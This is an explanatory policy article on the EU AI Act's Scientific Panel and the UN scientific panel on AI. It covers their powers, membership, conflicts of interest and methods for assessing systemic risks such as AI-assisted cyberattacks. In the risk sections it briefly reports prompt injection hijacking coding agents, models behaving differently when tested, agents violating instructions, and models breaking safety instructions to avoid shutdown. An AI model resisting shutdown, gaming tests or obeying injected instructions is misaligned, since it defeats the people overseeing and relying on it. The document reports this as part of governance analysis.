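# Government-appointed scientific panels for identifying systemic AI risks and mitigations

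## What these panels are and the law behind them

A scientific panel on AI risk is a group of independent experts appointed by a government or international body to identify the large-scale risks of advanced AI and advise on reducing them. Two such panels took office in 2026. The European Union's Scientific Panel (the EU panel) has 60 members and advises the regulator that supervises the companies building the most capable models. It can formally warn the regulator about a model and ask it to obtain a developer's confidential documents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) has 40 members and reports to the UN's member states on what research has established, but it has no power over any company.

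Both panels have less information than developers, the companies that build the models, which run most of the tests and see the results first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by a large international group of scientists, found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks, and about how well different safeguards work. The gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators can face a circular problem with these models. To show that a law covers a model, a regulator needs to know how much computation went into training, what the model can do and who uses it, but it cannot compel the developer to reveal this until it has shown that the law covers the model.

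Developers also have reasons to understate what they find, since a company that reports a serious risk may have to delay a release or pay for more safeguards. An anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, blamed "privatized profits but socialized harms", arguing that developers rush and spend too little on safety because they stand to gain trillions from very powerful AI and would not pay for a catastrophe. This is one person's argument, not a survey finding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes only that some researchers consider developers' incentives poorly aligned with thorough risk assessment.

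Governments employ few people who could check. The AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36. Hiring more is slow, and only partly because of money. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged that independent evaluators who can assess the most advanced models are even scarcer than the office's own staff. A panel of 60 is larger than the safety team it advises, though its members keep their jobs elsewhere.

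### What counts as a systemic risk

The EU panel focuses on general-purpose AI models and the systemic risks of the most advanced ones, rather than on AI risk in general. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk".

A general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, which is awkward because regulators know little about those models. But developers must tell the European Commission once they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, as its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

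A systemic risk, under Article 3(65), has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
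- It can spread at scale along the value chain, that is, from the model into the products that other firms build on it.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives these examples of systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

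Capabilities are hard to measure, so *Article 51* of the EU AI Act adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A developer training a model on 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second in total. The training run would reach 10²⁵ operations after a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the presumption would apply if it continued any longer.

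The model may not change in any important way during that last day. The threshold is a proxy, and under a recital of the EU AI Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), such thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. It also relies on developers to report how much computation they used. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society organisations complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

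A model below the threshold can still come under the rules if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a warning from the EU panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the model's size, the size of its training dataset and its number of registered users.

### Where the definition and the classification rule part ways

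Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that Article 51 does not fit the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). As Article 51 is worded, high-impact capabilities seem to be enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class. A very advanced model with near-perfect safeguards would then be included even if it posed no systemic risk. They argue that the law must also require a model to present a risk that meets all three parts of the definition. This interpretation makes the Act more coherent, but it goes beyond the text of Article 51, which requires classification when a model meets "any" of its conditions, the first of which mentions only capabilities.

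The word "specific" also makes the definition hard to apply. If it refers to whole categories of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, hardly anything qualifies, because older models pose risks in the same categories. But nearly everything qualifies if it covers any ability the most advanced models have, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues settle, somewhat reluctantly, on a reading by degree, in which a risk is systemic if its level is markedly higher in the most advanced models. An example is a model that gives a would-be weapon maker far more help than its predecessors could.

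That reading has the odd result, which they acknowledge, that a grave risk that old and new models pose equally is not a systemic risk in law. Their example is the image models, far from the frontier, that people use to make fake nude pictures of real women and children. A model can also drop out of the class when a better one appears, even though it is just as dangerous as before. They propose defining systemic risk by the harm and stating separately which developers must carry the extra duties.

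The other key term is also unclear. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a model that generates proteins, finds the Act ambiguous on whether a biological model can have the "generality" that the rules require, although biological weapons are among the dangers the rules are most plainly meant to address.

These are practical problems for the EU panel because its job includes advising on classification. Members who give that advice have to decide whether evidence of an advanced capability is enough, or whether the AI Office also needs evidence of danger.

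### The EU bodies and the panel's tasks

The European Commission is the EU's executive and enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office does this work within the Commission, and Article 3(47) treats every mention of the office as a mention of the Commission. The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes the Advisory Forum as a group of people from industry, civil society and academia, with permanent places for several EU agencies. The EU panel supplies scientific expertise, and its members must be independent of developers.

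The EU AI Act's *Article 68* lists the panel's tasks in its third paragraph. The panel is to advise and support the AI Office, in particular by

- alerting it to possible systemic risks of general-purpose models at EU level;
- helping to develop tools and methods for evaluating what models can do, including benchmarks (standard tests);
- advising on which models belong in the systemic-risk class;
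- advising on the classification of other general-purpose models and systems;
- helping to develop tools and templates;
- supporting national market surveillance authorities, which police AI products in each country, when they ask for help;
- supporting surveillance that crosses national borders;
- supporting the office in the "Union safeguard procedure", through which the Commission settles disputes between countries over action against an AI system.

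Most of this is ordinary expert advice, but a formal warning, which the EU AI Act calls a qualified alert, can lead to an investigation. The Act's *Recital 163* provides for an alert when the panel suspects that a model either poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. According to the same recital, the panel can ask for developers' documents because it needs them to do this work. The list of tasks does not include recommending mitigations, the measures that make a risk less likely or less harmful. Any role in recommending them has to come from the panel's general duty to advise or from other rules.

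### Three kinds of expert body

The EU panel advises a regulator, so it can send its findings to people with the power to act on them, but it also depends on that regulator. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the AI Office assesses whether a request for a developer's documents is necessary and proportionate, and decides whether to act on a warning.

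The UN panel reviews existing evidence. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The panel's work covers only non-military AI. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its reports reach readers without passing through a regulator, and its members come from every region of the world. But the resolution doesn't require developers to answer questions, so a danger that appears only in a company's internal tests will stay out of the panel's reports until someone discloses it.

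Mandated experts are people or organisations the Commission appoints to evaluate a particular model on its behalf. They can have much more access to the model than either panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to the model's source code and weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. However, mandated experts work only when the Commission appoints them, and only on the model it chooses. The Commission may pick them directly from the EU panel, so the same scientist could both give the regulator general advice and test a specific model for it.

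### From statute to enforcement

The EU built its system in stages:

- **June 2024:** The EU adopts the AI Act, which enters into force in August.
- **7 March 2025:** The Commission adopts the rules for the EU panel.
- **16 June 2025:** The Commission opens a call for members with its notice *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). Applications close on 14 September.
- **2 August 2025:** The duties of developers of general-purpose models begin to apply. The Commission cannot yet enforce them.
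- **1 June 2026:** The Commission appoints the 60 members.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains its enforcement powers. It can now demand information, obtain access to models, require mitigations, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers had duties for ten months before the panel was set up, and it was another two months before the Commission could compel developers to comply, in August. The AI Office still prefers to start with what it calls a technical compliance dialogue, a discussion with the developer about how to meet the rules, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that when the panel met in Brussels on 23 November 2026, its members were still working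 out the scope of their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

It is therefore unsettled whether a panel of outside scientists can lead the search for systemic risks or only add to what the AI Office finds. It is also unclear how much of what developers disclose in confidence other scientists should be able to check, given that publication could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. Another open question is how mandated experts fit in, if they can examine a model directly while the panel has to ask for documents about it.

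## Who sits on the EU panel and who directs its work

The EU panel's 60 members serve as individuals, and most of them work at universities. The European Commission selected them, assigns their tasks and decides which work it pays for. Members should therefore be independent of the companies whose models they assess, and they should also be able to raise a danger when the Commission would rather they did not. The rules that the Commission adopted in March 2025 protect members from developers' influence much better than from the Commission's.

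### How the Commission chose the members

The Commission had to hold an open call for members and consult the AI Board on the number of seats, which could not exceed 60. It chose the maximum. Members serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. Qualified applicants who were not appointed go on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace members who leave early.

Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience and "proven scientific impact", under the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

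- evaluating models' capabilities, tendencies and effects, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave;
- methods of risk assessment;
- technical mitigations and developers' risk management;
- risks from misuse and deployment, such as help with weapons, manipulation and discrimination;
- the use of models for cyberattacks;
- developers' own security, including the theft of a model's weights;
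- risks that emerge from the models themselves, such as deception, self-replication and AI that improves AI;
- measuring the computation that goes into training.

Members needed expertise in only one area, so a specialist in measuring computation may know nothing about biological weapons. The panel therefore covers the field only if the Commission chose members with the right mix of expertise.

Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act negotiations, tried to influence that mix. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, complained that earlier EU expert groups had consisted of AI generalists, often far from the technical frontier. He wanted people who had tested companies' advanced models from the outside, and members in their 20s and 30s who would do the work themselves. The European Commission had hundreds of applicants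 and seems to have followed at least part of this advice, since it described the new members as having experience in "frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact".

### Sixty seats and thirty countries

National quotas limited the choice of members. They cover 30 countries: the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU's extended single market. Each country should have at least one member and can have no more than three. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the 60 seats, or 48, leaving at most 12 for other nationals. One member per country fills only 30 of the 48 seats, so at least 18 must go to second and third members.

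The European Commission's list of members stays within these limits, with 49 EU and EEA nationals and 11 others:

| Members per country | Countries | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| One | The other 14 EU states, Iceland and Norway | 16 |
| Outside the quotas | Canada, UK and US (two each); Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine (one each) | 11 |

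Liechtenstein has no member. The rules allow this if no qualified person applied, or if filling the seat would have left a gap in the panel's expertise. Switzerland has one, Vincent Lenders, who counts among the 11 because the country is outside the EEA. (Zenner's article wrongly counted the Swiss towards the 48.)

According to Zenner, the member states had pressed the Commission to include the quotas, which needed their approval. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert ready for the work, and urged the Commission to use the exception. The membership list gives a rough idea of how much the quotas mattered. The minimum of one member per country explains at most 16 seats, because only 16 countries ended up with exactly one member, and some of those experts would probably have been appointed anyway. The limit of 12 experts of other nationalities had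 no effect, since the Commission appointed only 11. But seven countries, including Germany and France, reached the maximum of three, so the Commission could not have appointed a fourth expert from any of them, regardless of merit.

Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin count as Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese, but a German institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, announced their selection in *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel*. Mantas Mazeika holds one of Lithuania's two seats and is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026). The Irish chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at Cambridge, outside the EU.

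Some institutions have several members on the panel. According to the University of Cambridge, three are at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence: Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo. Two more, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, used to belong to the centre. Ten of the 60 panel members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, according to ELLIS (2026). Yoshua Bengio, one of the two Canadians, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small, and they help members share what they know. But when several expert bodies hold the same view, it may come from the same few people, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

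### Ties to developers

During their term, members may not work for a company that provides AI models or systems, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Limiting the ban to such contracts is sensible, because a ban on all contracts would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot. The Commission must therefore judge which contracts could affect a member's independence.

The ban applies to the member personally. It does not cover past jobs or shares, or a developer's grant to the member's university. It also does not clearly cover contracts between a developer and the member's employer. A researcher at a firm that tests models for developers could therefore qualify, even if the firm depends on those contracts for its income.

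The Commission handles such ties through disclosure. Its declaration form covers the previous five years of jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, seats on decision-making and advisory bodies, and expert testimony. It also covers research support, financial or otherwise, to the applicant or the applicant's institution. Applicants had to list current shareholdings above €10,000 in any one company, intellectual property that the panel's work might affect, and relevant interests of their partners, parents and children. AI Office staff can check the answers against public information, such as publications.

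Applicants who declare an interest can still be appointed. If Commission staff find a conflict, they can reject the applicant or appoint the person with restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints, so outsiders can look for ties that it missed or tolerated. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change.

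The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had argued for a much stricter approach two years before the appointments. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), its letter to the Commission, warned that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. The AI Act tells the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts of interest. ICCL thought managing them was impossible in these conditions. It wanted the Commission to appoint only people without conflicts and, if it ran short, to send the rest to the Advisory Forum. ICCL also argued that if the panel is not objectively impartial, developers can challenge decisions that rest on its work, and cited a pharmaceuticals case in March 2024 in which such a challenge had succeeded.

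The legal risk is real, but the letter is less convincing on where the experts would come from. It quotes an American official who found it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert", yet says the Commission will have no trouble finding enough neutral experts.

Zenner took nearly the opposite view. The best researchers often have some contact with industry, through grants, policy work or contracts to test models, and he saw no problem as long as enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. That standard works reasonably well for decisions that all 60 members vote on, but badly for the panel's ordinary tasks, which three people may carry out. In a team of three, one member with a stake in the result has a lot of influence, and the other 57 panel members may never see the evidence. The Commission has to consider conflicts again each time it assigns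 a task, and this check probably matters more than the one at appointment.

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close links between the UN panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. The EU's ban on jobs and contracts with developers would not cover a link to a developer's funder. An applicant to the EU panel might still have to declare such a link, either as research support or under the form's last question, which covers anything else that could seem to undermine their independence.

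### How the rules compare with those for medicines and food

Two older EU agencies also depend on outside scientists from fields with close ties to industry. Uuk (2026) describes their conflict-of-interest rules in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, a submission for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. Its rules also cover consultancy and strategic advice, including unpaid work and lectures that companies organise. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests over the past five years, including investments, jobs, advisory posts and research funding.

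The medicines agency imposes three years of restrictions, while the food authority requires five years of disclosure. The EU panel also requires five years of disclosure but has no equivalent of the medicines agency's waiting period, so a scientist who left a developer the day before applying could meet the formal condition. The Commission would see the old job in the declaration and could refuse the scientist, but it would not have to.

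The rules also do not stop a member from joining a developer the day after leaving the panel, though the duty of confidentiality may restrict what they can tell a new employer. Uuk recommended a 12-month bar on such moves for the mandated experts who test models, because experts might write favourable assessments in the hope of a job. A panel member who advises on whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class faces the same temptation.

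Copying the medicines agency would exclude some useful experts, however. Uuk accepts that AI is a younger and smaller field, and that experience inside a developer can help someone evaluate models. He proposed no restrictions on mandated experts' past ties until August 2028, to let people move out of industry, and stricter rules after that. A similar timetable would suit the panel, whose first term ends in mid-2028. The Commission could choose the first members from the experts available now and add a waiting period for later ones.

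### Who assigns the work and who gets paid

Members' independence from the Commission rests mainly on one sentence of the AI Act. In the text of Article 68(4) on the site of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they "shall neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" in their tasks. The Commission cannot tell a member what to conclude, but it controls most of the conditions under which members work:

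| Decision | Who takes it | What members can do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing members and renewing their terms | Commission | Nothing formal |
| Chair and vice-chair | Commission | Recommend candidates by majority vote |
| Who works on a task | Commission, after consulting the chair | Say that they are interested |
| Rules of procedure | Panel, by majority vote | Adopt only what the secretariat proposes and agrees to |
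| Public hearings | Chair, who may ask the secretariat to organise one | Ask the chair, if at least three of them want a hearing |
| Starting a warning or other task | Members | Start at any time |

The panel advises the Commission, and Commission staff run the panel's daily business. They form a secretariat drawn from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat handles conflicts of interest, checks that members follow the rules of procedure and publishes the panel's opinions, except where publication would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's "strategic interests".

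The European Commission can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the rules do not list unwelcome advice as a ground. Its call for applicants added a vaguer ground, being "no longer capable of contributing effectively". The regulation does not include this, and a dismissal on that basis alone would be open to challenge. The Commission may have more influence over members through renewal, since it can let a critic's two-year term run out.

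For each task the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It considers their expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and security. If it later hires one of them to test a model on its behalf, it must check whether the two roles conflict and, if they do, reassign the panel task. The European Commission's regulation is inconsistent about who makes these appointments. Article 7 names the Commission, Article 15 mentions a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat, and a recital describes the chair and secretariat choosing together. Unlike the recital, Article 7 is binding, and it only requires the Commission to consult the chair.

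Only rapporteurs and contributors receive pay, and only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Other members can claim travel costs and some subsistence, as far as the budget allows. Members may start work on a warning at any time, for example if they think the AI Office has overlooked a danger, but this work appears to be unpaid because the Office has not requested it. They would then need to persuade a majority of the panel to support the warning.

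Panel members who start their own inquiry might also have to work without the developer's documents. The panel gets confidential information through a request for assistance, which only a rapporteur can submit, and members cannot appoint a rapporteur themselves. The Commission could therefore block such an inquiry by leaving the post empty, without refusing a request for documents. There is no sign that it has done this.

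### Whether the Commission should have this much control

The Commission has good reasons to assign the work itself. Some tasks involve details that could help an attacker or a competitor, and the Commission is responsible if they leak. It also pays the fees from public money, and 60 people with other jobs could easily start more projects than anyone has time to finish or use. To check for conflicts, someone has to read all the declarations of interest and be able to keep a member away from a former employer. If members chose their own rapporteurs, they would be judging the interests of close colleagues, some from the same university.

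These reasons apply best to work that the AI Office wants done. They are weaker for warnings, which are most useful when the office has missed a problem or been slow to act. The office's own performance is then in question, and the Commission, which the office is part of, decides who may lead the inquiry and whether to pay for it. Even if officials act in good faith, a busy office will tend to request help with problems it has already identified, and members with limited time will tend to do paid work.

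In the panel's first months, the AI Office set most of the agenda, but members had some say. The European Commission reports that at the November 2026 meeting, the office presented its priorities for scientific input and invited members to suggest their own topics "for discussion with the AI Office". Members had also contributed questions to the office's requests for information from two developers. The panel nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The Commission seems to have accepted these choices, since Uuk's newsletter was using those titles for them by late November.

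The Commission could loosen its control over the panel while keeping its checks. It could set aside a small budget for tasks that members start themselves. It could also promise to appoint a rapporteur for any warning that a certain number of members want to pursue, unless it finds a conflict of interest or a security problem and gives its reasons. The Commission already has the power to appoint rapporteurs, so it could make this promise without a change in the law. The budget would probably require a legal change, because the current rules tie pay to requests from the AI Office.

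## How panels identify systemic risks

Panel members start from scattered evidence, such as a test score, a break-in or a company's announcement of a new model. From this they have to work out which models could cause which harms, how, and how likely those harms are, in a form that a regulator can use. The European Commission left the procedure for this to the EU panel's own rules, and the UN General Assembly set only general principles for its panel, such as independence and scientific rigour.

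A panel assessing a systemic risk has to define the question, gather evidence, trace how an AI capability could lead to harm, judge the likelihood and severity of that harm, and state how confident its members are and where they disagree. AI-assisted cyberattacks are a good example of a risk to assess this way because the public evidence on them is unusually detailed.

### From evidence to a named risk

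The question of whether AI is bad for cybersecurity is too broad to answer, so the EU panel would need narrower questions that match the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk. It would ask whether the most advanced models enable attacks that older models did not, whether the damage would be significant at EU level, and whether it could spread through the products that other firms build on those models.

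The panel must also specify who the attacker is. It may be a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's network, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) breaking in by itself, or an outsider hijacking someone else's agent. Evidence about one of these cases may be useless for another. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read. This is strong evidence about hijacking, but it reveals little about whether a model would help a criminal break into the hospital's network.

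For the criminal's case, the UN panel gathered evidence about the models' ability to find and exploit flaws in software, much of it concerning Anthropic's Mythos model. In a few weeks of testing in spring 2026, the newest models produced results such as these:

- They found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data.
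- They found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that processes video, in code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing anything.
- Starting from flaws in Linux that were already public, they wrote reliable attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

The CyberGym benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce known flaws in 1,507 tasks. The newest models succeeded in 83.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 66.6 percent for the previous generation and 22.6 percent a year earlier.

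All of this evidence can mislead. A model may have memorised the published answers to a benchmark, or may behave differently when it detects a test. Incident reports show that criminals already use AI, but not how often, because victims and developers don't disclose every case. Academic papers tend to describe models that are no longer the best. A panel can also ask people directly about things that no benchmark measures, such as how long a hospital's IT staff take to install a security update.

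That delay matters because a software flaw leads to disaster only if someone finds it, writes a working attack, gets into unpatched systems, and then disrupts something people depend on. The three results above concern only the first two steps. The last two depend on how quickly organisations install updates and whether many of them use the same software.

Defenders also have these tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with help from advanced models, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. (The United Nations report gives the increase as 1,000 percent, but its own figures imply at least 1,300 percent.) Each fix removes a way in for attackers, so the same capability could leave hospitals safer or less safe, which a panel would miss if it assessed only what models can do.

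Panels should judge likelihood and severity separately, because risks with the same expected loss can differ greatly in both. In one invented case, AI helps criminals commit 1,000 extra thefts a year that cost €100,000 each. In another, there is a 1 in 50 chance each year of an attack that shuts down hospitals in several countries and costs €5 billion. The expected loss is €100 million a year in both cases, but the second is much closer to what the AI Act means by a systemic risk, and it may not show up in statistics until it happens. Its probability would also be uncertain. If the true chance is between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5, the expected loss is between €10 million and €1 billion a year, and the panel should publish that range rather than a single number.

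The UN panel did not rate the likelihood or severity of the risks, so a government that can prepare for only one gets little help in choosing which.

Finally, the members have to say how confident they are in their findings. On the public evidence of July 2026, a panel could have been highly confident that the most advanced models can find serious flaws in widely used software, because its maintainers can check each flaw. The panel should have been much less confident about how many more attacks on essential services would succeed. Members who expected defenders to gain more than attackers could have explained why alongside the main finding.

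The panel would then have a usable name for the risk, perhaps "disruption of essential services through AI-assisted attacks on widely used software". This name is more helpful than "cyber risk" because regulators can see from it where to look for mitigations: access to the model, the speed of software updates and hospitals' dependence on the same products.

### How a question reaches the EU panel

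Most of the EU panel's questions come from the AI Office, although members can also start work themselves. A national market surveillance authority can also ask for the panel's help, and the AI Office must decide whether to agree within two weeks of receiving a complete request. If it agrees, the European Commission must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. For the panel's other tasks, including those its members start, the Commission may appoint them but doesn't have to.

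Article 7(5) of the Commission's regulation also lets the panel hold thematic hearings with stakeholders to gather evidence for its ordinary tasks or for a warning. Three members can ask for a hearing, and the Commission must publish its participants and conclusions.

A hearing on cyberattacks could bring in hospitals, insurers, volunteers who maintain free software, and AI developers. The panel could ask how long security updates take to reach hospitals and how many break-ins investigators have traced to AI. Hearings could be especially useful to members who start their own inquiry, since they may have no way to request a developer's documents. But the article does not oblige anyone to attend or answer. Publication also makes hearings a poor place to discuss unfixed flaws.

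### Lists of risks and what they leave out

The panel had an existing list of systemic risks to start from. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice names four that developers who sign the code must always assess in their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. These developers must also look for other systemic risks their models might pose. The panel's work areas in November 2026, which the European Commission published after the Brussels meeting, closely match these four mandatory risks.

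*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) had already compiled a much broader list of large-scale AI risks from the academic literature. The researchers tested two sets of search terms in three academic databases and kept the set that found more relevant papers (about 25 percent of a sample, against 13 percent). Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents, settled disagreements by discussion, and selected 86. From these the team drew 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk, such as gaps in knowledge and unclear responsibility.

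| Code of Practice (2025) | EU panel's work areas (November 2026) | Closest categories in Uuk and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN risks | CBRN risks | Warfare |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Control |
| Cyber offence | Cyber risk | Security |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks | Information; democracy |
| No equivalent | Evaluations (a method rather than a risk) | No equivalent |

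Eight of the 13 categories have no clear counterpart in the other two columns: discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, failures of governance, harms to non-humans, irreversible social change and the concentration of power. "Socio-technical risks" could cover several of them, depending on how the panel interprets the term.

This is not necessarily a mistake by the panel. Uuk and colleagues recorded what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible, and listed the categories alphabetically rather than by importance. Their first version was also based on a rapid reading of the 86 papers, all in English. Some categories would also be hard to fit within the AI Act's definition. Environmental damage, for example, comes from building and running many kinds of AI, not specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

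Starting with the Code's four risks lets the panel help the AI Office check assessments that the Code's signatories already produce. But the panel and the developers are then examining the same risks. Outside scientists could add most by studying risks that no developer has a duty to assess, and the panel's first work areas suggest that it has barely begun to do so.

Newer work has not settled which risks belong on the list. The 2026 survey of 272 experts addressed which risks should take priority, a question that a taxonomy leaves open, but expert opinion cannot replace evidence about how a harm would happen. The UN panel grouped its 2026 findings under seven subjects, from the economy to child safety, that include both benefits and dangers (United Nations, 2026). These subjects are much broader than the Code, but they are headings for a research review rather than a list of risks that a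 regulator could work through.

### The UN panel's first report

The UN General Assembly created the UN panel without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General held an open call, considered governments' nominations and recommended 40 people. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. Under its resolution, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot join. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, of Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

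The panel's future is uncertain, although its members have three-year terms. The Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during a review in the session that starts in September 2027. The panel also depends partly on donations, and Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported its first report.

The members first met in March 2026 and published their report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa said at the launch that they wrote it in "about a month and a half", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. They ran no tests of their own, and the report lists 386 references.

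The United Nations panel concludes in its report that AI models are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure them. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that agents already violate them in some cases. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some developers now hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

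The panel found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but acknowledged that scientists poorly understand how large this danger is. On jobs, it reported a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 percent among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but almost no effect in Denmark. The panel interpreted this difference as evidence that AI's effects depend on institutions. That may be right, but the results may also differ because the studies measured different groups of workers.

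The panel also used the term "systemic risk" more loosely than the EU does. It called sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, "a systemic risk with documented consequences", and linked it to several deaths. The harm is serious, but older and weaker chatbots flatter people too, so an EU panel member who cited the finding would have to show that the most advanced models make the problem markedly worse.

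At the launch, reporters repeatedly asked why the panel had made no recommendations. One asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. Governments could discuss policy at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the following week. Ressa added that leaving out recommendations makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

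This is a reasonable defence, though the panel did not fully follow the rule. It wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. Few readers would see these as neutral descriptions. The panel held back mostly on specific proposals, which a government short of experts would find most useful.

### The International AI Safety Report

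Another review of public evidence is older than both panels. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments asked for an international report on the safety of advanced AI, and the UK government commissioned Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition.

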